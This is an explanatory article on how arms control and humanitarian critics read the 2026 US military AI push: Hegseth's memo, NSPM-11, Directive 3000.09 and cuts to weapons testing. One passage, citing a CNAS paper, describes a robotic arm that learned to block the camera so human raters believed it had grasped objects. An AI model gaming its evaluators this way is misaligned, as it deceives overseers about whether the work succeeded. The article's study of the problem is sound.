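# How arms control and humanitarian critics read the US military's AI acceleration

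## What the United States changed, who objects, and how their claims can be checked

The United States Department of Defense has paid for research on artificial intelligence since the 1960s. In 2012 it issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It began Project Maven, which finds and labels objects in military imagery and video, in 2017, and adopted a set of ethical principles for AI in 2020. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force and to treat speed of adoption as decisive. Five months later President Donald Trump sent a similar order to all the national security agencies.

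Arms control experts, some former defense officials and campaign groups object to some of these changes. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which seldom criticizes a government by name, makes general arguments about AI in war that apply to the same changes. The concerns include skipped testing, civilian deaths and nuclear crises. The Pentagon broadly answers that people remain responsible for every use of force and that moving too slowly is the bigger risk. Much of the dispute is about two documents, both short enough to go through.

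### Seven projects

Hegseth signed the "Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War" (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense) on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026) published the six-page text, here called the January memo, on 12 January. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes two companion memos that Hegseth signed on the same day as the strategy. One reorganises the department's main data platform so that AI programs can draw on it, and the other puts the Pentagon's innovation offices under a single chief technology officer. The critics object to the January memo rather than to its companions.

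The strategy centres on seven "pace-setting projects". Each has one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and six months to reach a first demonstration. Two concern office work. GenAI.mil gives some three million staff access to commercial models, and Enterprise Agents is meant to speed up routine workflows. The GenAI.mil models include Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. Ender's Foundry concerns simulation, and Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. The other three, Swarm Forge, Agent Network and Project Grant, come closest to what the critics fear.

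Swarm Forge is an effort to get groups of cooperating drones into combat units. Hegseth's memo described it loosely as a competition in which elite units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads AI adoption in the department, asked more plainly for ways to command and coordinate autonomous systems in its March call for proposals, *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026). DefenseScoop, in *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026), gave the purpose as new tools for locating and destroying targets. MeriTalk reported that the CDAO wants complete swarm packages ready for operational units within 90 days, and wants the swarms to work where communications are limited or degraded. A drone that has lost its link cannot receive instructions from an operator, so its designers have to decide beforehand whether it returns home, waits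 or continues the attack.

Agent Network is headquarters software that uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Hegseth wanted the agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution"; the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the Pentagon named Pacific Command and Southern Command among the partners. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into structured options for a commander, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov (2026). Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reported the speed the Pentagon wants and the concern about who governs such agents.

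The strategy describes Project Grant in a single line of about a dozen words. The project is meant to move deterrence, the practice of discouraging an attack by making its consequences plain, from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". That could mean adjusting forces and signals toward an adversary almost continuously, with software estimating the reaction. It could also mean better planning tools, which is roughly how Defense One interpreted it in *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Such a short description is weak evidence for an argument about escalation.

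### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

Swarm Forge and Agent Network raise different problems, because drones in a swarm can be autonomous weapons, while Agent Network is a decision-support system. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon included this definition in the original Directive 3000.09, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. A decision-support system gathers and analyses data and recommends a target or an action, but a person formally makes the decision.

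Suppose a sensor picks up a water truck at the edge of a town. An autonomous weapon misclassifies it as a missile launcher and fires. A decision-support system makes the same error, possibly with the same model, but adds the truck to a list of strikes for an officer to approve or reject, which gives the officer a chance to catch the error.

That chance depends on time, information and habit. Critics of decision-support systems point to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. They also point to a gap in the rules. Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, so software that recommends but fires nothing falls largely outside it. The boundary is also unclear. Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

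Two similar phrases cause further confusion. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a summary of the 2023 version, the Department of Defense listed this beside a requirement to show adequate performance under realistic conditions. The phrase has never had a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association noted in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). "Meaningful human control" is the stricter standard that campaign groups and many states want in a treaty. British defence doctrine contains those words, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Defense One attributed them to the Pentagon in its coverage of the January memo, but they do not appear in US policy. Any claim that the United States has abandoned meaningful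 human control is therefore mistaken, because it never adopted that standard.

### New rules for buying and approving AI

Hegseth also changed how the department acquires AI. He wants the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he made the ability to meet that deadline a primary criterion in future purchases. He complained that the department had previously risked working with models that were months or years old. He ordered monthly figures on how fast the projects deploy, and a funding review for any exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI.

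He then created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the department's research and engineering chief and can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules set by the Pentagon rather than by law. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes data sharing, hiring, contracting, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks, and test and evaluation. As worded, the board's authority covers department policies in general, including Directive 3000.09, though Hegseth did not name the directive. Congress could stop the board from waiving a rule by writing that rule into law. The Arms Control Association reported that the defense bill the Senate Armed Services Committee finished marking up on 10 June 2026 would do this for the directive's review process. In the same draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

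Under a heading that contrasts "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", Hegseth gave the acquisition office 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That term bars suppliers from forbidding military uses that the law allows. (The AI company Anthropic refused to drop two such limits, and its fight with the Pentagon followed.) In the same passage, Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

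That last order has no list attached, so its reach is hard to judge. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, described the documents to be aligned. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the Pentagon's approach from ethical principles in 2020 through six "Responsible AI" tenets in 2021 to a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort. In those documents, Responsible AI meant building and using systems in a lawful, ethical and trustworthy way. Hegseth used the phrase to mean models free of suppliers' usage restrictions but, as far as the public record shows, did not cancel the earlier documents. The auditors still treated the 2022 plan as the source of officials' duties as of January 2026.

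### What the public text leaves out

The January memo does not mention Directive 3000.09, human judgment over the use of force, harm to civilians, crisis escalation, or nuclear weapons. It uses "civilian" once, for the department's civilian employees, and "escalate" twice, both times for referring a bureaucratic problem to a superior. Defense One noted that the memo does not mention ethics either.

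A rule stays in force even if a later memo doesn't mention it, and a six-page order about pace and purchasing wouldn't be expected to restate the law of armed conflict. Defense One ran a headline that put ethics "out", but its article acknowledged that Hegseth had not explicitly rescinded the policy on human control. However, the memo has many instructions about what to speed up and none about when to stop, and it isn't neutral toward older rules, because it orders that existing guidance be made to fit.

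Hegseth also separately sent a classified annex, which outsiders cannot read, with further special initiatives that he wanted accelerated. It may contain safeguards, or it may contain the most aggressive programmes. When critics or defenders argue from what the memo leaves out, their arguments therefore apply only to the unclassified pages.

### The president's memorandum

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role, and it replaced a memorandum President Joe Biden issued in October 2024. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out four "pillars". Adoption means removing unnecessary barriers and making the most advanced models available without delay. Adaptation means fitting commercial and open-source products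 to government use. Assurance covers testing, reliability and control, including a requirement that no company be able to disable or alter a system the military depends on. Accountability puts responsibility on commanders and agency heads.

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they may grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. The memorandum also has a classified annex.

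Trump's text differs from Hegseth's January memo by requiring rigorous testing and naming fewer civilian casualties as a benefit Trump expects from AI. Both differences count against the bleakest reading of the memo. But the accountability pillar in Trump's text is narrower than its name suggests. The obligations it places on commanders concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance, and Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The pillar does not address the people a strike might hit. The text mentions "human oversight" only once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. Like the memo, it does not mention nuclear weapons.

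Readers disagree about the directive. The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promised both advanced systems and responsible use. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, called the directive's treatment of rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) is more useful than either because it separates what Trump kept, the language on human accountability and civil liberties, from what he dropped, several layers of review before deployment. The journal also found no dedicated mechanism for enforcing the civil liberties promises, which leaves enforcement to the commanders and agency heads whom those promises bind.

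The reorganisation has continued. Two months after Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Who objects

Arms control experts want to make war less likely and less destructive by limiting weapons through treaties, or through domestic law where states will not sign treaties. They work mainly by reading bills, budgets and agreements closely. The Arms Control Association, a Washington organisation about half a century old that publishes the journal *Arms Control Today*, is typical. In its account of the Senate bill, the association goes through the clauses on autonomous weapons one by one, then notes that the Pentagon had proposed cutting the budget of its own operational testing office by two-thirds.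 The proposed cut is easy to check and bears directly on whether anyone could carry out the tests the senators want.

Former officials know from the inside how the rules work, but they disagree with one another, and some are hardly critics. Michael Horowitz ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office under Biden and had the task of updating Directive 3000.09. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he was not especially worried about another update because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), had warned its clients that the same update might radically change American policy.

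Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, each assess NSPM-11 in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Horowitz finds more continuity than change on paper. But he argues that a system of human accountability works only if the people who run it respect checks on their own power, and he questions whether this White House does. Nguyen is more favourable, and reads the memorandum as an attempt to require both speed and safeguards at a time when the government depends on technology it did not build. Both want Congress to act. Nguyen would have it write much of NSPM-11 into law, while Horowitz stresses scrutiny and a statute that keeps humans at the centre of decisions on force. Both helped to build the arrangements now under revision, so they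 are well informed but may be a little attached to them.

Unlike the others discussed here, the International Committee of the Red Cross is a neutral body with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions. It promotes international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Its staff need access to prisoners and wounded people on all sides, so it prefers to raise violations with governments in private and rarely names a state in public. Its published positions on AI are therefore general, and people who cite the Red Cross against the Pentagon have usually applied those positions to the United States themselves.

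Human Rights Watch and the other members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, openly advocate a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They document harm, publish legal analysis and lobby diplomats. They also criticized US policy long before Hegseth took office. Human Rights Watch (2023) granted that the revised Directive 3000.09 showed the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but called it an inadequate response. It objected to leaving the matter to national policy in the first place, so a better-drafted directive would not have resolved its objection.

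### Four grades of support, and a test for "new"

The critics' arguments are chains of premises, and the links are of uneven strength. A premise can have one of four grades of support.

- It is stated in a document when anyone can look up the words. That a Pentagon board may waive requirements Congress did not impose is a premise of this sort.
- It is shown by conduct when there is a record of what officials did. GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, and four answered that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets, as NPR reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).
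- It is carried over from research on other cases when the evidence concerns other people or other machines. If experimenters find automation bias among people monitoring instruments, a critic may expect it among officers reviewing targets, and has to explain why the two settings are alike.
- It is inferred from wording, speeches or silence when the critic reads an intention into a text. An example is the claim that the Pentagon cares less about civilians because the January memo omits them.

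These grades describe the kind of evidence, not its quality. A document proves that somebody gave an order, not that anybody obeyed it. The Barrier Removal Board's charter, for example, does not show how many requirements the board has waived, if any. The GAO answers come from ten projects out of several hundred, some of them at an early stage, and they do not show that the January memo caused the misalignment. A careful experiment from another field can be stronger evidence than either.

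Defenders' claims need the same checking. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions. This is a statement of policy from an interested party, and checking whether the military follows it requires records of actual operations.

The critics also say that the danger is new, which can be checked against policy from before 2025. Quite a lot of what they object to was already in place. Defense One counts the January memo as the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years and finds much in common with the Biden administration's 2023 version, which also pushed for rapid adoption of commercial models. An earlier GAO review had counted nine AI-related strategies and plans. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* still cites the department's previous adoption strategy as its authority, alongside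 Hegseth's memo. The power to skip reviews also has a precedent. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that both the 2012 and 2023 versions of Directive 3000.09 let the deputy secretary waive most of the senior review of autonomous weapons "in cases of urgent military need".

Other changes date from 2026: the 30-day target for new models, a standing board to remove requirements, the order to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, and the new meaning of Responsible AI. Some changes are harder to date. In 2023 the Pentagon's Responsible AI division received authority to hire ten people, and by February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, according to NPR. Those two figures don't show whether the office lost its staff under Hegseth or was never properly staffed.

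## The charge that speed now outranks testing

The broadest complaint about the January memo is that the Pentagon will rush AI to troops before anyone knows whether it works. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The Pentagon ranks speed above safety.
2. It is cutting or waiving tests to gain speed.
3. Systems that have had less testing will fail in combat.
4. Nobody will answer for the failures.

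Abou-Elias and Hartung touch on all four in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, published in the magazine Inkstick a month after Hegseth signed the memo. Both work at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. They argued that officials now have to put speed of deployment "over all else" and can bypass testing bottlenecks, and they raised "serious questions" about performance and accountability. In a later version for The Nation, *The Pentagon Is Going "AI First"*, Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026) went further, writing that the haste would "almost certainly" lead to flawed weapons and reduced accountability.

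The critics with the most direct experience of testing are Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, the last two directors of the Pentagon's operational testing office before Hegseth cut its staff in 2025. They write mainly about testing and failure, but they also want faster fielding.

### "Imperfect alignment"

Abou-Elias and Hartung support the claim about speed and safety with one sentence from the memo, in which Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the objectives people intend. If Hegseth used the word this way, he was accepting military software that may pursue the wrong objective.

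*Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses "alignment" in the technical sense. It describes an experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a robotic arm to grasp objects. The arm learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, so that the people watching thought it had succeeded. A system with this kind of fault can pass its tests and still fail at its job, and making it more capable may make the problem worse. CNAS still calls the urgency of the Pentagon's strategy appropriate, so a reader can accept the technical sense of "alignment" and side with Hegseth.

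Hegseth never defined "alignment". His sentence appears under the heading "Speed Wins", in a paragraph about learning speed, cycle time and adoption rates, and in the next sentence he orders the CDAO to measure how fast the projects deploy. Elsewhere in the memo he uses "align" twice, both times for fitting one policy to another. The strategy follows the president's AI Action Plan, and existing guidance must follow the strategy. "Imperfect alignment" could therefore mean that offices, contracts and programs do not yet fit together, and his point could be that waiting until they do is too risky, but the paragraph does not settle what he meant.

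Hegseth treats delay as the greater danger on either reading, so a document does support the claim that speed comes first. The critics themselves added that it comes ahead of safety, and "over all else" goes too far. Abou-Elias and Hartung also wrote that the Pentagon now measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. But the Department of War memo also calls for measures of "mission impact", which is a kind of performance, and ties future funding mainly to those measures and to usage. It includes no separate measure of reliability.

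Hegseth's November 2025 speech at the National War College is better evidence than the alignment sentence. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase turns out late, overpriced or defective, and operational risk is the danger to troops and missions in the field. He openly accepts that more purchases will go wrong. The idea has also spread to the Navy, whose July 2026 AI strategy repeated the point about imperfect alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy wants language models and AI agents to run on warships, including when an enemy has jammed communications.

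### The cuts at the testing office

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether new weapons work under realistic combat conditions. Congress created the post in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. Members of the armed services committees recalled this history in an August letter to Hegseth (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

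On 27 May 2025, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He told it to keep its "core statutory function" and drop everything else, and gave it seven days to send out dismissal notices. He estimated that this would save more than $300 million a year. He cited an internal study, and the lawmakers were still asking to see the analysis fifteen months later.

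Published estimates of the cut range from about half to three-quarters, partly because writers use different baselines. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. The order left 30. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the total had risen to 45 by January 2026, still 64 percent below the 126 authorised posts.

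The office also oversees fewer weapons programs. Its list held between 237 and 266 programs from 2021 to 2024, then fell to 173 in 2025. Some of the removed programs had finished testing, merged or ended. The office removed others because it decided they no longer needed its oversight, and only those removals would support the critics' charge.

GAO concluded that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the office less able to conduct oversight. Remaining staff took on programs outside their expertise, and the end of a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The most quoted warning in the audit is that weapons could now reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. GAO attributed this warning to the office's action officers, who assess individual programs, though press accounts tend to present it as the auditors' own conclusion. The action officers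 have an interest in the size of their office, but they are also best placed to know what it misses.

Defenders can reply that the tests Congress requires are still in force. Neither Hegseth's reorganisation nor the Barrier Removal Board can cancel them. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains that the law covers major programs above certain cost thresholds and any others that the testing director or the defense secretary designates. That protects the big programs, but a cheap drone or a monthly update to a commercial model may never come near the thresholds.

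Many new systems also arrive by a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition, which the law does not explicitly place under the office's oversight. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programs, Military Times reported, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more. Its staff fear that the armed services could use the route to avoid required tests. GAO has suggested that Congress consider naming these programs in the law.

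The Pentagon's actions therefore support the claim that it has cut testing, or at least independent oversight of it. But Hegseth ordered the cut eight months before the AI memo, and it covers every kind of weapon, so it is better evidence of his general view of independent testers than of his views on AI. The closest link to AI is that one of the two directorates he abolished handled emerging technologies.

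### Waivers, and a shortage of evaluators

The evidence that the Pentagon is waiving tests is weaker. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memo lets the Barrier Removal Board grant waivers without compensating controls, which are substitute safeguards such as closer monitoring of a system that skipped a test. But none of the critics discussed here names a test that the board has waived.

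Whether Hegseth is hostile to testing depends partly on how one reads his wording. Removing "blockers to" test and evaluation could mean removing whatever delays the tests. He used the same construction in a speech at SpaceX, where he promised "blowing up these barriers", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. But he ended the written list with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and "other" suggests that he counts testing rules among the obstacles. The critics probably read him correctly, though they are inferring his view from his wording.

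A more serious problem may be that the Pentagon has too few people to evaluate AI, whatever the rules require. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) make this case in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, arguing that a board can waive a rule but cannot supply engineers, computing power or test methods. They still call much of the work of removing barriers long overdue. Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, and Kane spent nine years advising Congress and the Departments of Defense and State.

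Critics point to the CDAO's Responsible AI office, which began building clearer test procedures in spring 2026 and then lost staff to a buyout scheme and a return-to-office order. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for AI in its 2026 defense act. By August the deadlines had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of the three. For now, the Pentagon relies on benchmarks supplied by vendors.

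NSPM-11 is supposed to correct some of this. Nguyen and Horowitz say its assurance standard requires testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump named no office to do the work and directed no money to it.

The department is also not yet moving as fast as Hegseth ordered. His order calls for models to reach every unit within 30 days of release, but in a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers, none reported getting a system approved for military networks in under six months. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and has not disclosed their status.

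### Do less-tested systems fail in combat?

Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, expect most failures to occur in the connections between systems. A drone that works perfectly on its own may still fail to connect through a particular network under particular conditions. In a swarm, or in a chain of sensors and weapons that share data, that one failure can end the mission. Each added system creates more connections, and each software update can break one that used to work.

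*The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), by Schmidt, Guertin and John Robert of Carnegie Mellon University, describes a few real cases. Troops discovered too late that a drone could not link with a Navy ship, and that an AI guidance system failed under electronic jamming. These are the kinds of failures the critics predict. But the paper does not identify the systems or the units, and it relies on a news report for both cases.

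The F-35 fighter is a better-documented example of late testing. Its evaluators needed an elaborate simulator for combat scenarios that they could not fly safely or affordably. By the time the simulator was ready, the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft. The faults that then appeared cost more to correct than they would have earlier, and the early aircraft carried more risk.

Kane and Chaudhry prefer the example of the Patriot air defense system. In 2003 Patriot batteries over Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust them. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Patriot was a mature system, tested for decades, while today's language models are new and do many different things. That makes the models look riskier, but it also weakens the Patriot case as evidence about testing,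 since the shootdowns happened despite those decades of tests.

There is one public measurement of AI that recommends targets. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Project Maven's software identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Models have improved greatly since then, so that score is a poor guide to the current system. Kane and Chaudhry complain that nobody outside the program can say whether the gap has closed, even after the military used Maven heavily against Iran.

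This evidence supports the premise that less testing leaves more faults undiscovered and that some of those will surface in combat, which is weaker than the premise the critics use. It comes mostly from research and experience with other systems. As Military Times noted, GAO's audit identified a risk but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. The Nation's "almost certainly" is a reasonable prediction if it means that some weapon somewhere will be flawed, but that was also true before 2026.

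The gap between fielding and testing isn't new either. Schmidt and Guertin cite a 2024 warning from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, that the gap was widening. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first AI chief, also judged the department "not well postured yet" to test AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Hegseth shrank the testing office while the problem was growing.

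### The case for fielding sooner

Delays in fielding software can also kill people. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot battery's software let an Iraqi Scud missile through at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. CNAS uses the case to show why reliability matters. The case supports the argument for speed at least as well, because the Army had already written a fix, which reached Dhahran the day after the strike.

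Hegseth's defenders apply the same reasoning to competition with China. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that overspending was among the greatest acquisition risks when the United States had an uncontested lead, and that falling behind is now a far greater one. It supports reform but warns that the changes will fail if they undermine the tests that show whether new equipment works. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* calls the choice between fast adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy". Testing can be slow, however, and *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists test and evaluation requirements among eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as its case study.

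Some former officials favour the new pace. Mike Brown, a former director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, was "very enthused" about the reforms as a whole, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. Brown was talking about clearer roles for the innovation offices and a simpler buying process, so he was not endorsing cuts to testing. In the same article, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, liked the idea of treating AI as a basic technology like electricity. He then asked how the military would know that an AI system's results were accurate, and whether it would need a separate effort to test them.

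Hegseth answers that use in the field is itself a test. He wants operators to have new tools early, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The argument has merit, since no test range reproduces everything an enemy will do. Schmidt and Guertin accept a version of it, with frontline units as "living testbeds", provided the trials are controlled and reversible.

Whether that proviso holds depends on the system. Field use is a good test of a drone's radio, because the operator sees at once when the link is lost and can report it. It is a bad test of targeting software. When the software mistakes a house for a command post, the strike destroys the building and may destroy the evidence of the mistake. Nobody learns of the error unless someone goes back to check, and a software update can't reverse the strike.

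Schmidt and Guertin also argue that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on equipment whose limits they don't know. They call this the paradox of "the speed of trust". They offer no figures for it, but some serving officers sound wary. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI in lethal force, according to SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*.

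### Who would answer for a failure

Abou-Elias and Hartung predict reduced accountability but don't explain how it would happen. Taken literally, the claim that nobody will be accountable is wrong, at least formally, because the January memo and NSPM-11 both make particular officials accountable.

Kane and Chaudhry imagine a strike on a building that a model misidentified with high confidence, approved by an operator whose training rewarded speed. Investigators would want to know whether anyone could have foreseen the error, but they would have no record to consult if nobody had measured how often the model made such mistakes. The operator could blame the software and the vendor could blame the way the military used it, but neither could prove the claim.

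By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had also removed all the testing office's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to Senator Warren's office. These reports, now harder to find, told the public which weapons had failed to perform. The lawmakers called the removal an apparent attempt to avoid disclosure, which is their inference about motive. In May, the testing office had still not sent Congress a report on the effects of the reorganisation, though the 60-day deadline had passed. The removal and the missing report support the narrower claim that outsiders will find it harder to establish who knew what. The stronger claim, that nobody will be held accountable, is an inference that no case has yet tested.

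### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a further change, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. It would have "service-like authorities", meaning powers close to those of the Army or Navy. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Hegseth aims to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Fighters, engineers and entrepreneurs would work together in short cycles, and frontline units would have more say over the money. Hegseth presented this as a lesson from Ukraine, where he thinks adaptability has mattered more than any one type of drone.

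A transition team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to get the command working. Under a 30 November memo, the team must discuss the new powers with Congress by the end of December, and the Pentagon must send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but the team's leaders wrote that Hegseth can delegate whatever authorities he already has if no legislation comes, Vincent reported.

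Specific criticism of the command is still scarce. Vincent's two reports quote no opponents, and the critiques of testing discussed above all predate the announcement. The older argument still applies, because Congress made the testing director independent so that the people buying a weapon would not be the only judges of whether it works. A command that both buys drones and fights with them would have good reasons to want ones that work and would hear about faults quickly, but it would also be judging its own purchases. The mission statement the Pentagon approved covers building and sustaining unmanned systems rapidly and cheaply and does not mention testing, though one sentence is weak evidence of what the command will do. The powers Congress grants it, and whether its drones go on the testing office's oversight list, will be better evidence.

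## The charge that the human judgment rule for weapons was dropped

In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (3 March 2026), Human Rights Watch accused the Pentagon of dropping the main rule that autonomous weapons have to meet. The group wrote that the January memo had "apparently removed" a requirement that people who operate these weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

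Governments were meeting in Geneva that week to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, and the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic a few days earlier. Human Rights Watch wanted the governments to support and strengthen a draft treaty on these weapons. Its piece is short and openly advocacy, but the accusation is unusually easy to check because the memo and the directive are both public.

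The memo neither removes the rule nor mentions it. To support the accusation, Human Rights Watch quoted only the phrase "Military AI Dominance" from the memo and argued that adopting AI faster in pursuit of such dominance "would contravene those standards". The group was predicting how faster adoption would affect the rule, which doesn't show that anyone repealed it.

The Pentagon also normally retires a directive by explicitly cancelling it. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the current version in 2023, and its first page lists the 2012 text as cancelled. The January memo does not list 3000.09 as cancelled.

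### What the directive requires

The rule is one sentence about weapon design in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09. It applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot has aimed at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous. The directive does not apply to cyber operations, mines, unarmed drones or software that is not part of a weapon.

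Much of the remaining text sets out how to put the rule into practice. A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the state of the system and switch functions on and off.

The directive requires the armed services to test each weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and to test it again when the software changes. These duties apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, and whether or not the operational testing office oversees it. The directive therefore still formally covers the cheap drones and fast-track programs that can fall outside Congress's testing law.

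Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the Pentagon's research chief for the first and its acquisition chief for the second. At the first stage, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second stage, the weapon's developers must have demonstrated what they planned at the first.

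Four kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously;
- weapons that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

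The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

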